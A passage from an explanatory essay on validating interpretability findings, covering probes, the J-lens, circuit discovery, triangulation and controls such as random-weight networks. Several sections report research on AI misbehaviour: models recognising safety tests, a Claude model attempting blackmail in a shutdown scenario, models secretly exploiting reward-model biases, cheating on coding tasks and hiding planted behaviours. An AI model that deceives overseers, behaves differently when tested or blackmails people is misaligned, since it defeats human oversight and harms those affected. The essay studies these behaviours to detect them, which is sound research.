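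The ratings of different states tended to rise and fall together, although the probe scores did not. This suggests that the models had a general tendency to give high or low numbers, like the tendency to give flattering answers in the office workers example. The models' ratings of themselves were related almost as strongly to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant". Larger models distinguished better between themselves and the user, but their ratings didn't become more specific to the matching probe.

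### Recognising a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied this in six models, using a probe, the models' own words and steering.

The researchers calculated the probe's direction from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt described the model as talking to a real user and the other described it as talking to an AI evaluator. They then tried the probe on real user messages and on questions from MASK, a test of honesty. In each model's best layer, a randomly chosen MASK question had more than a 70% chance of scoring as more test-like than a randomly chosen user message.

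Random directions didn't separate the two groups as well, so the result isn't just a general property of the activations. But the groups may also differ in subject and style, so the direction could represent the kind of text rather than whether the model is being tested. The same difference appears in early versions of the Olmo models, which had learned only to continue text. A better comparison would include test questions written like ordinary chats, and exam questions that real users had copied into their chats.

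Heidari and colleagues measured what the models expressed by having another language model score 3,000 responses to MASK questions from each model, on a scale from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0, meaning they gave no sign of recognising a test. The *rank correlation* between these scores and the probe's, which measures how similarly the two order the responses, never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. In four of the six models, it was below the highest value for random directions.

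This weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the models recognised the test without mentioning it. All the questions came from one test, so the probe and the words had little variation in whether there *was* a test to follow. The scarcity of nonzero scores also limits the correlation. The most talkative model gave them in 6.1% of its responses. If those had been exactly the responses with the most test-like probe scores, the rank correlation would still have been only about 0.41. For the least talkative model, with 0.17%, it would have been about 0.07. (This calculation counts each response separately and treats all nonzero scores as equal.)

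Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards the "evaluator" side of the direction, which raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This shows that the direction can affect what a model writes about tests. However, the direction came from prompts that mentioned evaluators, so it might only make the model more likely to write about them, just as the Golden Gate Bridge feature leads a model to write about bridges. Testing whether removing the direction changes behaviour other than talk about tests would be more informative.

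### Words that a model might say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried such an intervention as part of a broader study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that some internal variables in Anthropic's Claude models work like a *global workspace*. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, most of the brain's work is unconscious, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many processes can read.

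Their main tool is the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here records how much each number in the final layer changes when a number in an earlier layer changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over a thousand texts:

J = average of (change in a present or later final activation ÷ small change in an earlier activation).

They multiply an activation by J and apply the model's output layer to get a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A high score means that, across many contexts, such an activation tends to make the model output that token now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the activation unchanged. Each token also has its own direction, and the *J-space* consists of the activations built by adding up a few of these directions.

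The J-lens is derived from effects on output, so it isn't surprising that it helps predict the model's words. Detecting unstated steps in the model's reasoning is a harder test. In completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the intermediate step is "spider", which the model doesn't write. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and when the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

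A rival explanation is that the spider direction already contains some of the direction for "8". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing swaps at different depths. Swapping the unspoken step, "spider", took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used "spider" to work out the number.

They also represented each concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations from prompts about it. They then split this average into the parts inside and outside the J-space, and swapped each part separately. The first results column shows how often the new item was among the model's top five answers when the model had to name something it had thought of. The second shows how often the new answer to a two-step question ranked first.

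| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the average inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the average | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's place in the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the average's variance in the naming task and 10% to 15% in the two-step task. The researchers rescaled the swaps in the naming task to the same size, so the difference there didn't come from one swap being larger. These results are strong evidence that the directions carry steps of the model's reasoning, at least when a single word can name the step.

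Other tasks didn't depend on the J-space in the same way. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's example of an author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, even though the word "Spanish" had appeared in the J-lens. A concept can therefore be readable with the J-lens without being used for the current task.

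### Is it a workspace?

The claim about a workspace goes further than the claim about reasoning steps, because it also requires many processes to share the same information. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping one item in prompts that asked for different facts about it. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the answers about capital, language and continent. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the words.

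Another test measured how much the J-space can hold. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read appeared in the J-lens at once. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only a few. So the J-lens can show a word the model hasn't read, because the word belongs to the current topic. This kind of limit differs from a limit on how many separate items a person can remember.

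Most of this evidence depends on the J-lens and could share its faults, but one experiment began with a measurement that didn't use it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model mixtures of two country names, gradually changing the proportions from one to the other. In early layers, the activation also changed gradually. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Meaningful words begin to appear in the J-lens at about the same depth. This agreement is evidence that something in the network changes there, but a sharp switch between two countries could happen without a workspace.

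A more modest interpretation fits many of the results. A model that has to answer in words may store intermediate steps in a form related to words, and several later processes may use that form. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model has all the parts of a workspace in the brain. They found no clearly separate processors, and information passes forward through the layers without looping back. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

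Reports of experience are a poor way to settle the matter. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, over part of the network, made the models describe both their own processing and other people's experiences more mechanically. Like the numeric ratings, the effect wasn't specific to the model itself.

Outside comment on the study is not fully independent evidence either. Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose model of the brain inspired much of the work, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that they had several exchanges with one of the researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Such exchanges can improve a study, but they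 don't replace replication by another group.

The J-lens also provides the missing behavioural evidence on test recognition. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens as the model read the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about thirty such words and ran the model 30 times on each of six prompts. The share of runs in which the model described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, compared with none of the 180 runs without the change.

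If the change had made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance that all 13 attempts would occur in the altered runs would be about 1 in 10,000. This is stronger evidence than an increase in talk about tests, because blackmail is a different kind of consequence. But the words "fictional" and "simulation" could also describe a story that isn't a test. And the altered model still declined to blackmail in 93% of runs, so recognising a test was not its only reason for declining.

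### Looking for a planted objective

When researchers plant an objective in a model, they know at least part of the right answer in advance. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from *reward models*, programs that rate responses during training. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the model learned that these programs had biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and learned to exploit them without telling users. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found the objective without knowing it beforehand.

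That result shows that the objective could be discovered, but four teams are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If each team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would be consistent with any chance from about 20% to 99%. The total also doesn't show which methods led to the successes, or how much one method added to another.

Gurnee and colleagues later used the J-lens on the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 readings at the start of responses, even for a question such as 17 × 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens didn't show them in the trained model. However, the researchers already knew the objective. A team that didn't would have had to pick out the two words from a list that also contained "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

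The two words could also come from what the model had learned about reward models rather than from an aim to please them. Chalmers warns that a system can represent an outcome without having it as a goal. Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues strengthens this concern. They studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, first by reading documents about cheating and then by trial and error. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the J-lens after the model had read the documents but before the trial and error. The J-lens may therefore detect the topic of the training documents as well as an intention.

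Sheshadri and colleagues compared methods on a larger scale, with 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, each in two ways, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing to them. Their AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied passages for the investigated model to continue. Tools that used activations or steering did worse than the best tools of this kind.

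Several methods reached the same answer about one behaviour, a hidden bias against laws on AI. The table covers a model that learned this behaviour from documents describing it.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Continuing passages written by the helper model | 15 |
| Continuing answers that the helper model began | 15 |

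These tools make different assumptions, and each raised the success rate. But all of them could have picked up traces of the same training documents. When models had instead learned behaviours from examples, and had received the stronger training against confession, no tool raised the overall success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Much of the success may therefore depend on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Because the researchers added one tool at a time, the results don't show how often two tools are right when they agree.

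### Which rivals remain?

The table compares the main interpretations with the rivals that the evidence weakened and those it left open.

| Interpretation | Rivals the evidence weakened | Rivals it left open |
|---|---|---|
| This direction stands for validity | A direction for any two-choice answer | The truth of the conclusion; acceptance of a claim |
| This direction stands for truth | A direction for any two-choice answer | Common belief; likely text; what the prompt supposes |
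| This rating reports the model's state before the question | The rating makes no use of the probed states | A general tendency to give high or low ratings; a state that the question created |
| This direction stands for being tested | A random direction separates the prompts equally well | The kind of text; a direct effect on words |
| These J-lens directions carry steps of reasoning | The swapped direction already contains the answer | Little for the tested cases; steps that no single word names |
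| The J-space is a global workspace | Its contents affect only what the model says next | A shared format for intermediate steps, without a workspace |
| These words reveal a hidden objective | All similar assistants produce the same words | The topic of the training documents |

Researchers were best able to weaken rival explanations when they compared two cases that differed in one relevant respect. Comparing the rating question with an ordinary message showed the question's effect, and swapping the representation of "spider" at an earlier point than the answer distinguished an intermediate step from its result. None of these studies tested whether a state encoded truth rather than common belief, or an intention rather than the topic of the documents that taught the model that intention.

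Many of the remaining rival interpretations involve properties that tend to occur alongside the favoured property in text that people write. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models may confuse validity with truth because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises. More examples of the usual kind would not separate such properties, but even a small set of misconceptions that the model rejects could begin to distinguish truth from common belief.

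## What if the lines disagree, or agree for the wrong reason?

Researchers who study an internal variable with several methods may get conflicting results. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, argues that such conflict is normal in science, and that agreement looks common only because historians and philosophers concentrate on successes such as Perrin's.

His example is a dispute about how influenza spreads, which was unresolved when he wrote. Clinicians tended to believe that people caught it only through close contact, because outbreaks rarely spread over long distances and hospital staff rarely caught it without giving close care. Some virologists thought it could travel through the air. They could point to a grounded aeroplane on which one passenger infected many others, and to mathematical models of sneezes. Health departments had to decide between cheap surgical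 masks and expensive fitted ones. A 2007 British guideline cited the "balance of evidence" but did not explain how to weigh the evidence.

Stegenga distinguishes two kinds of conflict. Results are *inconsistent* if one supports a hypothesis and another supports its denial. They are *incongruous* if they are so different in form that it is unclear how they bear on the same hypothesis. Suppose a probe detects deception with 90% accuracy, steering along the probe's direction changes a fifth of the model's answers, and an activation oracle outputs the description "unease" for the state. It is unclear whether these results agree, though they don't contradict one another. Stegenga argues that scientists have no principled method for combining such evidence, and that an appeal to varied evidence is "worse than useless" when the variety caused the conflict.

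One case can't show that conflict is the norm, as Stegenga acknowledges. His point about the missing method is more serious.

### Can conflicting evidence be combined?

Stegenga later compared combining evidence to combining votes and offered a proof that no acceptable rule for combining evidence exists. Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, replied that the comparison fails, using an example with three methods and three hypotheses. The last column of the example gives methods 1 and 2 a tenth of the weight of method 3.

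| Hypothesis | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Total with equal weights | Total if method 3 is far more reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| y | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| z | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

If we look only at the rankings, they form a circle: two of the three methods rank x above y, two rank y above z, and two rank z above x. Taking the scores into account favours y, and adding information about reliability changes the answer to z. There may be good reasons to ignore how strongly voters feel in an election and count everyone equally, but scientists have no such reason to ignore the strength of a result or the quality of a method. Lehtinen adds that anyone who selects some evidence as relevant has already given the rest a weight of zero, so some comparison between methods is unavoidable.

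Lehtinen grants that no algorithm determines the weights. Gelman and O'Rourke (2016) describe statistics as a way of combining evidence, in which single analyses are steps in a longer process of publication, criticism and meta-analysis. Likelihood ratios also help with incongruous results, because they put an accuracy score, a changed answer and a description on one scale. The researcher asks how probable each result would be under each interpretation. These probabilities are often hard to estimate, but they depend on how the methods behave, which researchers can investigate.

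Conflict can also be informative. Kuorikoski and Marchionni, in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, argue that the purpose of using several methods is to control for the likely errors of each. On that view, a disagreement is a reason to look for the error. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) draws on clinical research to defend agreement as an aim of inquiry, and scientists can aim for agreement even when they haven't reached it.

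*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments on zebra finches with conflicting results. When experimenters briefly silence a certain brain region, the birds' singing breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The first result suggests that the region is necessary for song, but the recovery suggests that it isn't. The explanation is that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that receive the region's signals, and these can recover in time. Someone with only one of the two results would have had no reason to look for this explanation.

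### One good method or many?

The philosopher Robert Hudson argues in *Seeing Things* that scientists should rely on their most reliable method and can ignore the others. When existing results leave several hypotheses open, he recommends *targeted testing*, which means looking for independent evidence that a particular method works. Although Stegenga has his own doubts about varied evidence, he rejected most of Hudson's case in a review for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

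Hudson complains that nobody has explained what it means for methods to be independent. Elliott Sober had argued that two witnesses are better than one if their reports are conditionally independent. Hudson replied that one witness's report would then also be independent of itself, so a second witness would add nothing special. Stegenga points out that a report isn't independent of itself, because once a witness has said something, the probability that she said it is 1, and it usually wasn't 1 before. In *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, Hudson (2026) still treats agreement between experiments and agreement between witnesses as the same kind of argument.

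Stegenga also objects that ignoring weaker methods throws away evidence. Suppose one small randomised trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2%, and ten large studies of a less reliable design find that it raises the risk by 1%. A doctor shouldn't look only at the trial.

Whether Hudson's advice does any harm depends on how many weaker methods there are and what faults they share. In an invented example with two equally likely interpretations, the best method is right 95% of the time and favours H. Each weaker method is right 60% of the time and favours the rival.

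| Weaker methods that favour the rival | Probability of H |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Two, independent | 89% |
| Ten, independent | 25% |
| Ten that are always right or wrong together | 93% |

If two weak methods disagree with the best one, ignoring them makes little difference. Ten methods that share every fault count as only one, but ten independent methods that disagree should change our minds. Hudson's advice also assumes that we know which method is best. Targeted testing can help us find out, and interpretability researchers need that part of his proposal most.

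### One tool, many settings

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) argues that several methods may give the same wrong explanation, so each should give consistent explanations of closely related cases before it is compared with the others.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this for circuit discovery, which looks for the part of a network that performs a task. The network was GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, and the task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about Ann, Tom and the salt. A company might include such a circuit in the technical documents that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, so Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same account.

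He varied seven choices, using only options from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involved. The *flip rate*, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations of settings lead to different statements, was 73.2%. The table shows what the rate would be if everyone made the same choice on one of the seven.

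| Choice | Options | Flip rate after standardising it |
|---|---|---|
| How to score a circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| What to put in place of removed activations | 7 | 70.1% |
| What the search tries to preserve | 7 | 70.2% |
| How strict to be about circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to alter the input text | 4 | 70.9% |
| How to word the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Which random sample of prompts to use | 5 | 73.1% |

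The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that the circuit was spread over many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it had few components, mainly in late layers.

Some of this variation comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. A small circuit in late layers could be the core of a large one that begins earlier, so both statements could be true. However, when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they were in, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of matching size disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the search results aren't purely random, but they aren't reliable enough to establish even which layers a circuit is in.

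The circuits were also not different descriptions of one mechanism. The median pair shared only 4% of their combined connections. Paired circuits were both right or both wrong on an example 60% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracies.

The exact figures deserve some caution. One of the seven search options crashed every time. More than half of the remaining 15,840 combinations produced no circuit that met the size rule, and one scoring method accounted for 52% of those that did. Mahale also weighted every combination equally, though an expert might prefer some to others. Mahale studied one model and one task, and had not yet run a planned repetition on a second model.

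Even so, the result weakens any claim of agreement that leaves out how many settings the researchers tried. The question about layers has only three possible answers, so anyone who tries four settings will find two that agree. A reader who sees only those two can't tell whether they were typical.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

Lines of evidence can also agree because they share a fault. Stegenga mentions mesosomes, structures that biologists once saw in cells under the electron microscope. Mesosomes appeared when scientists prepared cells in several different ways, and some took this as evidence that the structures were real. Biologists now think the preparation created them, though historians disagree about what to conclude from the case.

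*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a similar warning in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 1,000 places and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 50 will look significant.

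A network with random weights, which has learned nothing, is the equivalent of a dead salmon. In the paper's experiment, the language model BERT was given random weights and run on 300 film reviews. Several summaries of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. According to the paper, other researchers have found apparently meaningful autoencoder features in random networks. Interventions can mislead in the same way. Sutter and colleagues used them to match untrained models to an algorithm.

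Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, but the probe succeeds for a different reason. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn that the activations produced by "dreadful" usually go with bad reviews. The activations do contain information about sentiment, but it comes from the words, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

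Several methods could agree for the wrong reason if they all respond to the words in the input. For example, a probe might find sentiment in a network with random weights, an autoencoder might have a feature that is active for words of praise, and a language model might label that feature "positive sentiment".

The remedy is to run the same analysis on networks in which the supposed mechanism can't exist. If a probe scores 85% on the trained network and 80% on random ones, training accounts for only about five points. If the trained network scores higher than all 20 random versions, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. To check for a shared fault, the researcher can count how often all the methods produce the same finding on a random network.

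Other controls are easier to run. Researchers can shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random or randomize the weights in just one block of layers. They can also test a partly trained copy of the network to see whether a finding appears before the network can do the task. The paper calls beating a random network a low bar. A direction that distinguishes test questions from ordinary chat by their style would easily pass, since the network learned about style in training.

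### Agreement about a direction the network doesn't use

An intervention can mislead even in a trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2023 study by Makelov and colleagues, which found that patching only part of an activation can create an illusion by switching on a different pathway.

For example, suppose a network judges whether reviews are positive, and two of the numbers in one of its activations are u and v. On ordinary texts, u is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but later layers don't use it. v is always 0, but later layers would make the network answer "positive" if v rose above 0 and "negative" if it fell below 0. The network's normal answers are computed elsewhere in the network.

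A researcher takes a negative review and patches in values from a positive one.

| What the researcher patches | u and v afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only u | 1 and 0 | Still negative |
| Only v | −1 and 0 | Still negative |
| Both numbers | 1 and 0 | Still negative |
| Only the position along the direction (1, 1) | 0 and 1 | Positive |

The last patch changes u + v from −1 to 1 by adding 1 to each number. This pushes v to a value it never has on real text. A probe along the same direction would also succeed, because v is always 0 there, so u + v equals u. Probing and patching would therefore agree on a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

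The warning sign is that patching both numbers has no effect. A direction isn't suspicious merely because later layers don't use part of it. If v were 0.5 for positive reviews and −0.5 for negative ones, patching both numbers would reverse the answer, even though u still had no effect. Even when patching the whole activation fails, the network may still use the direction, since another pathway may compensate for the change. But the researcher needs further evidence before claiming that it does.

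A label can also be right for one set of texts and wrong for another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues as reporting illusions about single neurons. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of translating "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires choosing a gender. If every doctor in the researcher's texts is a man and every man is a doctor, the researcher can't tell a neuron that is active for doctors from one that is active for men. Only the "doctor" neuron would be evidence that the network infers gender from profession. Applying several methods to those texts would not settle which neuron it is. Lee and colleagues also describe a "refusal" feature, from an autoencoder trained on chats, that failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

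### Testing methods where the answer is known

A *known-answer test* checks a method on a system whose builders decided in advance what its internal variables mean. A simple case is a network with random weights, where the correct answer is that training has encoded nothing. Researchers can also write a network's weights by hand, as Sun and Toneva did, or train a network to follow a chosen design.

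*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a trained network of this kind. The network did the same sentence-completion task that Mahale studied, and the researchers knew which of its connections belonged to the circuit. Each method scored every connection for importance. The middle column of the table shows the chance that a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit scored higher than one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5.

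Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so each method's score there was the difference in behaviour between the circuits it found and the whole network, averaged over many circuit sizes. A score of 0 is best.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, with values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
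| Attribution patching, with average values | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching in several small steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Comparing activations without any intervention | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Patching each connection in turn was the best method on GPT-2 and the worst on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that the effects of changing single connections may not predict the effect of changing many together. They had only one known circuit, so the reversal could be specific to that network. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to assume that a circuit which reproduces a network's behaviour contains the right parts.

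The GPT-2 scores may also share a fault with some of the methods. Mueller and colleagues tested every circuit by inserting values from another input, and methods that searched for circuits in the same way did better than methods that used averages. They expected this because the search resembled the test.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable in ordinary models, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. One method learned its directions from the hypothesis under test. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, patching the features it found produced the predicted answer 79% of the time, averaged over layers. The rate was 56% for patching selected neurons, 48% for autoencoder features and 43% for the whole activation.

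In two-digit addition, every method performed at chance when used to look for the "carry the one" step in Gemma-2. Either the model doesn't add this way or the methods can't detect the step. Testing the methods on a network known to carry the one could help decide between these explanations. The results are from April 2025, when Mueller and colleagues also opened public leaderboards for newer methods.

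### Measuring how often methods are wrong together

Researchers can measure the faults two methods share by testing both on labels already known to be right or wrong. Suppose they have 50 features with correct labels and 50 with *decoys*, which are plausible but wrong labels. They use each method to accept or reject every label. Suppose each method alone accepts 45 of the correct labels and 10 of the decoys.

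| Verdict | True labels | Decoys | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 41 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Only one accepts | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Neither accepts | 1 | 36 | 0.03 |

Each method alone has a likelihood ratio of 45/10, or 4.5. If the methods were independent, their combined ratio would be 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20. The measured ratio when both methods accept a label is only 41/6, or about 6.8. If a new label has a 10% chance of being right, acceptance by both methods raises that to 43%. Assuming independence would give 69%.

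The difference comes from the decoys. If two independent methods each accepted 10 of the 50 decoys, they would share about two on average, and would share six or more only about once in 500 trials. The shared decoys are worth examining one by one, because whatever they have in common is probably the source of the error.

The middle row partly answers Stegenga's complaint. In this example, a label that only one method accepts is just as likely to be right as before. The ratio might be different for another pair of methods, and it might matter which of them accepted the label. Researchers can find this out by counting, without a general theory of how to combine evidence.

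Fifty decoys give only a rough measurement. If both methods wrongly accepted the same 6, the true rate of joint error could plausibly be from 4.5% to 24%, putting the ratio between about 18 and 3.4. The known cases must also resemble the unknown ones. Obviously wrong decoys will make any pair of methods look good, and results from a small network built for the purpose may not carry over to a large language model.

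### Published standards

Several recent proposals set out what researchers should show before claiming that methods agree. Mechanistic Validity's web page *Verdict Tier 4* calls a claim about how a network works "triangulated" only if it is supported by at least two methods whose possible faults don't overlap. Two kinds of activation patching don't qualify, because they make the same assumptions about interventions. Researchers must also report how much the resulting circuits overlap, test the claim on other data or other sizes of model, and make at least three testable predictions, with two confirmed by different methods. If the methods turn out to share a hidden assumption, the claim no longer counts as triangulated.

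The standard gives most weight to the *robust core*, the components that every method finds. This is sensible when the methods have different faults. But methods with a common fault will also find the same wrong components, so a large core doesn't show that the methods have different faults.

Mahale's standard requires no judgement about which settings are correct. Researchers list every defensible combination of settings, run them all and report the share that leads to the most common conclusion. A regulator that tolerated 20% disagreement would require a share of 80%, and Mahale's own study reached 41.1%. Even a high share could result from an error common to every setting, so the standard tests consistency and can complement a known-answer test but not replace it.

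*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state what kind of question an explanation is meant to answer, how uncertain it is, and which alternatives remain. Lee and colleagues ask that claims be falsifiable, reproducible, and able to predict new failures. To find out what a component does, and not just that it matters, Hu and colleagues recommend predicting where and when the effects of a change should appear and what should stay the same.

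### A study design

These proposals fit together into one procedure for testing an existing interpretation. Researchers can explore as informally as they like beforehand, provided they test the result on new data. Suppose a team suspects that a direction in a language model represents deception.

1. The team writes down the claim and its rivals. It states whether it means that deception can be read from the direction, or also that the model uses it. The rivals might be sarcasm, fiction, formal denial and the style of the training examples, with "something else" as a further option.

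2. It chooses cases on which the rivals differ and records what each one predicts. A sincere but false statement is a useful case, as is a lie in casual language. The plan should also state which results would count against the claim, and carry a date that others can check. Mahale wrote two abstracts before his main experiment, one for each possible outcome, so that he couldn't present either as a surprise.

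3. It picks methods that are unlikely to fail together, such as reading the weights and patching between fresh examples. It also patches the whole activation, in case the direction works only by switching on an unused pathway.

4. It keeps the labellers apart. One person or model writes the label and another tests it on new passages. Neither knows the team's hypothesis or sees the other methods' results. If labellers choose from a list, it should include "none of these".

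5. It runs every method on baselines: random directions of the same strength, shuffled labels and a network with random weights. It also tries a simple alternative, such as asking the model directly, to see whether the more complicated methods add anything.

6. It measures joint errors on known cases that resemble the real one, such as models with planted behaviours. The number of cases limits how strong a conclusion the team can draw. If both methods accept 82% of true labels and never accept the same decoy, 50 decoys support a likelihood ratio of at least about 14, and 300 support one of at least about 80.

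7. It reports every analysis, including settings that crashed, methods that disagreed and changes to the plan, with a note of whether each change came before or after the team saw the results. It gives the share of settings that support the claim and uses the measured joint ratio in place of the product of separate ones. If sarcasm still fits every result, the report names it as a surviving rival.
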